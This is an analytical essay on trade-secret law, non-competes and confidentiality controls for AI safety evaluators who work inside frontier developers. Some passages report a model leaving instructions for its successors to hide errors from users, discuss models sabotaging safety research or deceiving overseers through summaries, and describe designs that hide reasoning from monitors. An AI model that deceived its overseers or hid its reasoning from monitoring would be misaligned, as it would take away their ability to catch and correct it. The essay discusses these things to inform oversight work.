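In an ordinary trade-secret case, the evidence is often visible from outside. For example, a salesman leaves with a customer list, and his new employer starts calling the customers. In *Autodesk v ZWCAD* (2015), the plaintiff could point to identical oddities and bugs in the rival's software, which made independent development very unlikely. An AI developer seldom has such clear evidence, because a training recipe leaves few visible traces in the finished product.

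A second law-firm article on Mondaq looks to *WeRide v Kun Huang* (2019), a dispute between makers of self-driving cars, for a way round this. WeRide's former chief executive and its head of hardware had allegedly taken source code to a new company, AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code before the court gave it access to AllRide's. AllRide had demonstrated its technology ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have built it independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the middle of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors used the bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert said that the code would have been useful only with the radar there. The judge accepted this evidence and granted an injunction before trial.

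The argument from speed is weaker between frontier developers. AllRide was a new company with no earlier product, whereas Developer B already has thousands of engineers, large computing clusters and its own research on reinforcement learning. If it improves its model three months after hiring Ruth, it can say, usually truthfully, that it was going to do so anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose that A thinks there is a 5% chance that Ruth passed on its scoring scheme, and then learns that B has started using a similar one. If B had an 80% chance of adopting such a scheme with her help and a 40% chance without it, the discovery raises the probability that she told B to only about 10%, and a civil court requires more than 50%. Suppose instead that B's scheme repeats a mistake peculiar to A's, which B would have a 50% chance of reproducing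 if it had copied the scheme and a 0.1% chance of making independently. The probability then rises from 5% to about 96%. But a person working from memory is much more likely to pass on the general idea than the mistake, so a case in which Ruth took no files would rarely produce evidence this strong.

The Mondaq article attributes much of the difficulty to the opacity of the models, and quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei admitting that nobody fully understands how theirs work. Getting evidence from B seems the bigger problem. A doesn't have to trace any of the model's abilities back to A's scheme. It only has to show that B's engineers used the scheme in training, and B's settings, experiment logs and messages would record what they did. But A can usually demand those records only after a judge has let the case go ahead, and the judge will first want specific allegations about B's conduct,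 which A may be unable to make without the records.

Other employees at B are the people most likely to know about the leak. If one of them moves to a third company or falls out with B, A may learn of it years later. Federal law gives A three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

### What changes if Ruth takes files

If Ruth copied A's records without permission, she committed misappropriation when she copied them, and A can sue before she uses them. A can also show a judge its logs, which record the documents she opened, when she opened them, and where she sent them.

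Judges can act quickly on such evidence. On 2 September 2025, within weeks of xAI's complaint against Li, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for a forensic examination of up to 14 days. He had to hand over his passwords and list every place where he had stored xAI's information, and he could not delete anything. Until xAI confirmed that all its material was gone, he could not take any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff or customers.

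The order was based on the confidentiality agreement that Li had signed with xAI. A judge could impose similar terms on Ruth under trade-secret law even if she had signed no such agreement, but A would have an easier time if she had. In extreme cases, federal law also allows a judge to order the seizure of property without warning the defendant, to stop a secret from spreading.

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the order. The withdrawal protected xAI but weakened its other lawsuit, because Li could not have used xAI's secrets at OpenAI if he never started work there. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him was still active in June 2026. A would face the same tradeoff with Ruth. If it acted early to keep her away from B's models, it would probably prevent harm but lose any chance of damages from B.

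A dispute over files can also lead to restrictions on the new employer before anyone proves that it used them. Apple sued OpenAI, Tan and a former hardware engineer, Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026, and asked for an injunction in August. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and Davila can enforce the promise. OpenAI also has to make forensic copies of devices belonging to 14 employees. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but Davila thought inspecting every device and repository would be a "huge ask".

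OpenAI denies Apple's allegations and countersued on 27 November. According to Arab News' *OpenAI countersues Apple in row over trade secrets, suppliers*, OpenAI accuses a former employee who returned to Apple of sending himself dozens of OpenAI documents and then presenting OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff. Apple says it found no evidence of this. OpenAI gave no reason for withdrawing its motion to dismiss Apple's case. Neither company has yet had to prove its case at trial.

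A smaller dispute is closer to Ruth's circumstances because both companies serve AI developers. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred a data-labelling company from using or disclosing information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring a rival's employee (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026)). Recruiting a rival's employee can therefore lead to an injunction against the new employer when the plaintiff has evidence of what information was passed on.

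### Criminal liability

Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, an individual can go to prison for up to ten years, and an organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times what the stolen secret is worth to it, whichever is greater. That worth includes the research costs the organisation avoided, which could be very large for a frontier training method.

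Unlike a civil plaintiff, a prosecutor must prove that the accused intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) concludes that these requirements should protect people who acquire a secret inadvertently or innocently. If Ruth lets slip the size of A's training run over lunch, she has probably broken her contract and may have misappropriated a secret, but a prosecutor is unlikely to call it theft. A prosecutor would be much more likely to do so if she copied the training records a week before accepting B's offer.

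A criminal investigation can hinder the civil case. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that when Li appeared before Lin, he was already under criminal investigation and the authorities had seized some of his electronics. His lawyer argued that parts of the proposed order might force him to incriminate himself. Lin let him identify the parts he refused to obey and asked both sides for further argument. Meanwhile, xAI had to wait for some of the information it most wanted.

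The federal law also applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if an act furthering the offence takes place in the United States. Someone who copied an American developer's files in London and delivered them to a company in San Francisco could therefore face prosecution in the United States.

### Whether a court can keep Ruth out of the job

A would prefer to stop Ruth from joining B at all. Under section 1836(b)(3)(A) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Civil proceedings*, a federal judge may restrain actual or threatened misappropriation but may not prevent a person from taking a job. The judge may attach conditions to the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, and "not merely on the information the person knows". If Ruth has no files and has made no threats, A's only evidence is what she knows, so it can get no conditions under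 the federal act.

If Ruth had taken files, A could ask a judge to keep her off particular work. In *Waymo v Uber* (2017), Waymo found from its logs that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving. He went on to run Uber's self-driving programme. Judge William Alsup kept him off Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors described in the files, but let him do other work there. The equivalent for Ruth would be an order that kept her off B's reinforcement-learning team but let her test B's safeguards.

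Even if Ruth had signed a non-compete, it would not help A in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court applied it to a tax manager whose contract with an accounting firm barred him for 18 months from doing similar work for clients he had served there. The court rejected the firm's argument that such a limited restriction should stand. An evaluator's contract that barred Ruth from working for developers she had examined would be much like the one in *Edwards*.

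Two laws that took effect in 2024 strengthened California's ban on non-competes. One makes non-competes void regardless of where or when they were signed, and lets workers sue employers who try to enforce them. The other made it unlawful to put a non-compete in an employment contract, and required employers to tell affected staff that their existing clauses were void. Other states still enforce non-competes to varying degrees, and a federal court set aside a nationwide ban in August 2024 before it took effect.

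A confidentiality agreement can also be void under section 16600 if it is broad enough. In *Brown v TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have barred a trader from working anywhere in his field. A developer that defined everything Ruth learned about AI testing as confidential would risk the same result. She could defend herself more easily against a broad agreement than against one that named architecture, reward design and unreleased results.

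Some states offer a third route, *inevitable disclosure*, under which a court may restrain a worker from taking a new job because they could not do it without using the old employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's California business and knew its plans for sports drinks when he left for Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete, and PepsiCo could not point to any documents he had taken. A federal appeal court upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade without drawing on what he knew. The judges also faulted his lack of candour about the move.

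If Ruth's case came under Illinois law, as Redmond's did, A would argue that anyone who designs rewards for B will think about A's rewards. The argument would be much weaker if B hired her to attack its monitoring systems, because she could do that job without A's recipe. Being open with the evaluator about where she was going would also help her.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock manufacturer tried to use it against a sales executive who had gone to a competitor. The court refused because the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete that the employee had never signed. Federal trade-secret law similarly bars courts from placing conditions on someone's employment merely because of what the person knows, but courts in other states can still apply their own law.

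### The same move in England

English courts also treat a non-compete as a restraint of trade, which is void unless the employer can justify it. They will enforce one that protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and is no wider or longer than necessary. They will also enforce garden leave, during which a departing worker stays at home but is still paid and employed, and so may not start work for a competitor.

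Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses non-competes. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave. One former employee complained that few companies want to hire someone who can't start for a year, and said "That's forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that DeepMind staff wrote to him every week asking how to escape the terms. Google replied that its contracts are in line with the market and that it uses non-competes selectively.

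If an insider's lead over outsiders is only a few months, as Buck estimates, much of what a person knew will be public or obsolete after a year's wait. This protects secrets, and it is also why researchers dislike long waits.

Suppose Ruth's evaluator is in London and its contract provides for six months of garden leave. An English court might well enforce it, but the evaluator would have to show that it had an interest of its own to protect, since the secrets belong to A. It could argue that developers will stop admitting its staff if those staff can go straight to a competitor. That seems a good argument, though no English court appears to have decided the point for an AI evaluator. Keeping the period short would help, since a year's leave is harder to justify for a tester who saw one training run for four months than for a researcher who helped to design it.

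The leave is expensive for a small organisation. If a quarter of an evaluator's staff left each year and each received six months' paid leave, its salary bill would rise by an eighth, or five salaries at an organisation of 40 employees. The evaluator could reserve the leave for people who had worked inside a developer. A developer could also offer to pay for it, but departing evaluators would then depend financially on a company they had examined.

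TechRepublic found that some British researchers were considering a move to California to get round their contracts. If Ruth moved there, garden leave would probably still bind her while she remained an employee, because an English court could order her to honour a contract governed by English law. A non-compete that began after her employment ended would conflict with the 2024 legislation if she took a job in San Francisco. The outcome would depend on which country's court heard the case first and whether the other country's court respected its order.

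### Evaluators who work for governments

If Ruth had worked for CAISI, the American government's evaluator, another criminal law would apply. Section 1905 of Title 18 forbids federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information that they receive through their official duties, unless the law authorises the disclosure. *The Economic Espionage Act*, by the patent law firm Oblon, notes that the section is particularly important to technology companies that deal with the federal government. An offender faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

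The section is stricter than the law on theft because the prosecution need not show that the official meant to benefit anyone. But it may be weaker against disclosures made after an official leaves, which are the ones that worry developers. It covers a person "being an officer or employee" of the government, which suggests that it applies only to disclosures made while in office. If Ruth told B about A's scheme three months after leaving CAISI, prosecutors would have a stronger case under the ordinary law on stealing trade secrets.

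Britain has no close equivalent for commercial secrets. The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects information about matters such as defence, intelligence and international relations. Only some of what the AI Security Institute learns about a model would fall into those categories, such as a finding about how the model could help someone attack a military network. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority where a foreign power is involved, so it would not normally cover a move to a private rival. A former institute employee who gave one American company's training methods to another would more likely face civil claims for breach of contract and breach of confidence. Korbak and Matthews, who both went from the institute to OpenAI, would have left under duties of this kind, and nobody has accused either of breaking them.

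### Reporting a danger to the authorities

Trade-secret law has an exception that matters more to evaluators than to most workers. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for including it in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors and consultants. An employer that does not mention it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from a worker it failed to tell.

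If Ruth found training records at A proving that it had lied to a regulator, she could therefore give them to the government, but not to a newspaper or to B. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note that disclosing secrets to competitors, the media or the public remains illegal, and think fears that whistleblowers will leak commercial secrets are overblown. They also suggest that the results of a safety process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be trade secrets even if the process itself is. Ruth could often report what was wrong without describing A's methods.

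The immunity has gaps that particularly affect evaluators. It depends on a suspected violation of law, and Wilson and colleagues point out that no American law specifically governs the development of dangerous AI. An evaluator who believes a model is unsafe but can't name a law the developer has broken may have no protection. The immunity is also worded as a defence to trade-secret claims. If the information is confidential but not a trade secret, the developer might still sue for breach of contract, and Ruth would have to persuade a court that enforcing the agreement against her would be against public policy.

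Ruth would also have little protection against retaliation. Wilson and colleagues want any new law to cover independent contractors, unpaid advisers and interns as well as employees, and they support Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A California law has since come into force, in January 2026, that protects some employees of frontier developers who work on serious risks. By its terms, it covers the developers' own staff. If A objected to a report she made to the government, it could end the evaluator's access without dismissing anybody.

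### How much a lawsuit can prevent

A court that finds misappropriation can award A its losses, B's gains or a reasonable royalty, and can add up to twice that amount if the conduct was wilful and malicious. Money is a poor substitute for a secret that B has already learned, so A also cares how fast a judge can act. The wait has varied. Lin restrained Li within weeks. Apple waited about three months from filing its complaint to OpenAI's promise. Levandowski took his files in December 2015, Waymo's investigator identified the downloads the following October, and Alsup issued his order in May 2017, about 17 months after the files were taken. A secret that is valuable for only a few months could be worthless by then.

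The law can do more about files than about ideas. A judge can order Ruth to return a document, and an examiner can check whether she kept a copy, because files stay where they are until someone deletes them. If she has told three colleagues at B about A's scoring scheme, a judge can forbid B to use it, but those colleagues will still know which experiments are worth running.

Protection therefore has to come mainly from deterrence, which probably affects B more than Ruth. B would gain one competitor's idea, parts of which it may already know, but would risk having its engineers questioned under oath, its devices copied and its products delayed by an injunction. Akhlaghi advises companies that hire from competitors to forbid managers to ask what a candidate learned at the old firm, even as a joke, and to have each new employee sign a promise to bring no confidential information. B could do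 both for Ruth in an afternoon. The promise would not stop her from unknowingly using what she remembers, which is the most likely way for A's secrets to reach B if she has no files.

People who have done nothing wrong also face legal threats. According to CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight*, OpenAI's countersuit accuses Apple of encouraging staff to mix work files with personal ones, then sending them home the day they resign, with no chance to separate the two. OpenAI calls the results "trapdoors" that let Apple accuse leavers of theft. Apple replies that it trains staff to keep work files separate and does not pursue people who retain them by accident. Whoever is right, an evaluator's employee who has worked in several developers' systems could easily still have an old document. Ruth would be much safer if the evaluator and A went through her accounts with her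 before she left, and A would then know whether she had kept any of its files.

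## How developers and evaluators limit what staff can carry away

The law can do little about what a former evaluator remembers, so developers and evaluators rely mainly on controls that apply before anyone resigns. Most of these controls limit which secrets staff see in the first place. This protects against both careless and dishonest staff, and it does not depend on which state's courts would hear a case.

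Anything a developer hides from an evaluator's staff because they might later join a rival is also unavailable for the evaluation. Withholding customer records barely affects an assessment of a model's behaviour, but withholding training records can make the evaluator miss the main finding. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has said that during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its successors to hide errors from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model could easily have missed that.

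### METR's silos, codenames and training

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The levels cover its funding, policy work and dealings with developers, as well as the models it tests. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation know which developer built an unreleased model, what it can do and when the testing will happen. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among staff, and eventually publishes much of that work.

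The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so staff don't have to remember it. Software stops staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. METR also makes a private copy of its testing code for each evaluation, and only people on the project can open that copy, send prompts to the model or read its answers. These access limits probably do more than METR's other measures to restrict what departing staff take to a new job, because researchers can't remember material from projects they were never on.

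METR's codenames offer much less protection when staff leave. They hide companies' identities from eavesdroppers, intruders and anyone who receives a misdirected message, but the researchers who use them will still know after resigning which company each name stood for.

METR gives new staff one-to-one training in which a colleague role-plays someone asking awkward questions. It also gives them standard replies and a list of easy mistakes, some of which are not obvious. A calendar entry can reveal a visit if it appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Betting on a public prediction market about a subject METR has inside knowledge of can reveal that knowledge. Saying that METR does *not* have access to a model can also be revealing, because a listener who collects enough denials can work out which models it does have access to.

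Under METR's policy, staff may comment on developers only from public information. For example, they may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no developer has anything close to a certain capability, presumably because listeners would assume that METR had checked.

METR staff flag possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR praises people who handle secrets carefully. Like the log of slips, these practices depend on somebody noticing and admitting a lapse, and they no longer apply once a person leaves. METR says its confidentiality measures mainly target leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but also give some protection against insiders by limiting who knows what.

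Silos also make evaluation results harder to interpret. Suppose a METR researcher sees a model behave oddly when it runs out of time on a task. A colleague on another project may have seen the same thing in a competitor's model and know the cause, but neither can describe the case to the other in detail. In an organisation with fewer than 50 staff, the best person to interpret a result will often be outside the silo. METR reduces the problem by sharing its methods internally, so colleagues can at least criticise how someone ran a test without knowing the result.

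### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic has given its outside evaluators different levels of access and freedom to publish. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What a narrow investigation needs, as judged by Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Middle | More than in the lowest tier | Findings without approval; Anthropic may require some redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
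| Highest | Roughly what an employee sees, including how Anthropic trains models and runs safeguards | Much the same as in the middle tier |

METR is the only organization in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reviewers in the lowest tier can still receive a lot of information. For a pilot review of the previous report, SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it.

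Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, since a company can judge an evaluator's discretion only by working with it. It also means that evaluators have the least freedom to publish at the start, and that Anthropic decides when they get more.

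The six METR staff in the highest tier have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. Enforceable contracts cover this team. Anthropic has in effect written METR's practice of silos into an agreement, under which the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, is walled off from the team's work.

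The laptops also make it hard to leave with files, by accident or on purpose, because Anthropic can log what a visitor opens and take the machine back on the last day. The information barrier has the usual drawback that METR's other researchers have to trust what the six tell them.

Besides customer data and legally privileged information, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, partly because it fears leaks and partly because it thinks architecture usually has little bearing on risk. If the information turns out to be relevant to risk, Anthropic may share it after explicit internal approval.

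### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions to what METR publishes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the redactions may cover only the same three kinds of information that Anthropic withholds from METR's staff. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage qualifies, but METR may dispute the decision in public and state how much access it actually had.

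These terms are much looser than those of a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Anthropic could veto METR's review of the August risk report or redact any part of it, but did neither before the review was published on 20 October. According to 春夏冬, the exchanges before publication led only to small wording changes and better methods in METR's experiments.

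The October review also gives rare evidence of how much redactions can matter. The unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report included examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how its monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public evidence suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a picture, even if everything in it was true.

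Evaluators can correct for this without giving a rival anything useful. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it compared the public text with the original and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. For its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on secrets from four developers, METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this.

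### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI limits its evaluators mainly by giving each a defined project, while Anthropic gives METR's team general access with a short list of exceptions.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
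| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire also publishes what it learns |

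Within those projects, OpenAI gives Apollo's team access to some very valuable material. The team may see relevant code and data sets and the results of reinforcement-learning runs, including the rewards, and may query versions of a model saved partway through training. Rewards are close to what a rival would most like to know about how a model is trained. A member of that team who later joined a competitor could therefore know a good deal about one project but little about the rest of the company. A member of METR's team at Anthropic would have a broader view but should not know the architecture.

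OpenAI may withhold material to protect its intellectual property, or on grounds of security or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, UA.News reports. Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment, and a record must be kept of its formal conversations with staff, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

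Under OpenAI's attestation rule, Apollo says in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one of the monitoring systems was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. If it has no logs and OpenAI will not attest to the gap, Apollo can report only that it asked OpenAI to confirm something and OpenAI refused, so readers could not tell whether the matter was serious.

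The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers misremember things and may describe a secret without realising it is one. But it gives OpenAI something close to a veto over facts that employees know and haven't written down, which are the facts an evaluator has to be on site to learn. It doesn't prevent leaks by departing staff, since the evaluator has already heard what the engineer said.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit on publication. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, whether OpenAI agreed,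 and how the answers affected its conclusions.

### Clauses about the next job

Access controls include few rules on where evaluator staff may work afterwards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded work. Transluce mentions no restriction on later jobs in its account of its terms. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

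Such screening depends on the quality of the information behind it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman is mainly worried about biased findings, but the gaps also matter for trade secrets, because a developer about to open its training records would want to know whether any of the evaluator's visiting staff had an offer from a rival.

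### Whether OpenAI's terms meet its pledge

Critics compare the November agreements with Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says none of the four projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's primary job. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's project is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that in that proposal METR asked for access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions.

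Narrow scope is a bigger problem when evaluating a company than when evaluating a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, an evaluator can't tell from the records of a single training run whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses its models.

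The dispute became public in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The safety group Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo had insufficient access and would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

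OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae, neither man has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell where the limit on access is. A published list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce has promised, would largely show where it is.

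OpenAI cites the lack of common standards and the need to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. It says the evaluators had input into the protocols. Boise State Public Radio reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its researchers' "most sensitive tools and models".

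The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, since even OpenAI's own announcement doesn't describe the access as employee-like. Secrecy justifies some of the limits better than others. OpenAI has a plausible excuse for not opening Slack, because a company's chat mixes safety discussions with personnel matters and every other team's secrets, but it could still open the channels of the teams under assessment. The short list of projects is harder to justify by secrecy. An evaluator checking whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments would mostly read approvals, incident logs and minutes, which contain fewer commercial secrets than the training rewards Apollo may already see.

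### Observers and single-developer rules

In October Reuters reported that two further controls were under discussion. Developers' employees might observe embedded teams as they work, and people embedded at one developer might not be allowed to work inside another at the same time.

An observer could stop a visitor from photographing a screen, which no access log would record. Otherwise observers add little, because the developer already owns the laptop the visitor uses and can log every file, and nobody can observe what a visitor remembers. Observers could also seriously damage interviews. Reuters reports that METR asked developers in October to allow private conversations with staff. OpenAI's employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders, and they are unlikely to volunteer a problem while another employee takes notes.

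An observer also learns what the evaluators look for and what they ignore, which could help a developer prepare for the next assessment. If developers want observers, it would make sense to limit them to the rooms where visitors read the most sensitive records and keep them out of interviews.

Banning staff from being embedded at two developers at once would do more to protect secrets. It would keep someone from reading one company's training plans and then asking a competitor's engineers about theirs the same day, when even a well-meant question could give something away. But it would still let someone leave one developer on Friday and start at another on Monday with the first company's secrets fresh in mind. To protect secrets until they lose their value, the rule would also need to require a gap between assignments.

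The rule would also require a lot of staff. If METR put a separate team of six inside each of the four developers that took part in its Frontier Risk Report, it would use 24 of its 25 technical staff. A ban on whole organisations would be far worse, because few evaluators can do this work. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted on such a ban.

A strict rule would also make it harder to compare companies. Someone who has seen how several companies monitor their AI agents can tell whether one is unusually lax, but under the rule nobody at the evaluator could make that judgement from direct knowledge. The teams could still compare conclusions, such as a rating of each company's monitoring on a common scale, without sharing the details behind them.

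### Reading on site, or reading a summary

Brundage and colleagues propose that a developer show auditors information it will not hand over by letting only part of the audit team read it on site, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Companies already do something similar with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Reading on site prevents copying, and restricting access limits how many people know the secret. If two of six evaluators read a document, the other four can later take any job without the developer worrying about that document.

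How long evaluators can read a developer's data matters as much as where they read it. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident started as a two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had been allowed to read only at OpenAI's offices for a fixed two days, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set.

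The other proposal is for an AI system to read material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis, so that they carry away only what it contains. The Hugging Face investigation is also the best available evidence on how well this works. There was so much material that the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. The investigators could go back to the transcripts when a summary looked odd, which auditors who had only the summary could not do.

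Evaluators could check the summaries against a small random sample of the originals. If summaries leave out something important in 5% of documents, reading 50 originals would turn up at least one omission with a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. If only 1% of documents are affected, the probability falls to about 40%. Evaluators can therefore use a sample to detect a summariser that is generally unreliable, but they may well miss a single important omission.

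Evaluators would also have to consider which model writes the summaries. If a developer's own model summarised the records of how that developer's models misbehave, it could easily hide the misbehaviour if it was willing to deceive its overseers. Using a different company's model would avoid this, but the developer would have to give a competitor's product access to its secrets. An older model with downloadable weights, running on the developer's own computers, might be the best compromise, although it would probably write worse summaries.

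### An architecture that hides a model's reasoning

All these controls depend on someone being able to separate information that is valuable to a rival from information that is relevant to risk. That is nearly impossible for the kind of design that people inside OpenAI argued about before the October dismissals, which lets a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Such a design would be a valuable secret if it made a model more capable, and it would also weaken any safeguard that relies on reading what the model writes.

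Anthropic's claim that architecture usually has little bearing on risk is probably true of most architectural details, such as the number of layers in a model, but it doesn't hold here. Anthropic's exception for relevant information could cover this case, but Anthropic decides whether the information is relevant enough. Even if it told METR's team, it could redact the details from METR's report, and METR could say only that it disagreed.

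OpenAI's promise not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable gives even less protection. The design would be both unfavourable evidence and intellectual property, so OpenAI could truthfully say it was withholding it to protect intellectual property. An evaluator could not show that the unfavourable evidence had also influenced the decision.

An evaluator could measure how much the safeguard had weakened by testing the model, without learning how the secret design works. The evaluator can give the model hard problems, forbid it to write out any working, and see how difficult a problem it can still solve. If it solves problems for which the previous model needed a page of working, it must be doing more of its reasoning out of sight. The evaluator can also put a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the model uses it. But these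 tests need a trained model, and by then the developer has paid for the training and will be reluctant to abandon the design.

An evaluator would have to know about the plan to warn anyone earlier. A few of its staff could read the design on site, but this control is weakest here, because the central idea of a new architecture may be short enough to remember and explain in a brief conversation. The developer could instead answer one narrow question, such as how many steps of computation the model can take between one written word and the next. The evaluator could use that figure to compare the new design with the old one. If the figure leaked, a rival would learn that the approach was worth trying, but not how to make it work.

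Evaluators can also give different readers different amounts of detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Transluce's findings on OpenAI's internal models will go to the Foundation's committee in this way. If a design hid a model's reasoning, the evaluator could publish how much harder the model had become to monitor, and tell the committee why in time for it to ask for a different design.

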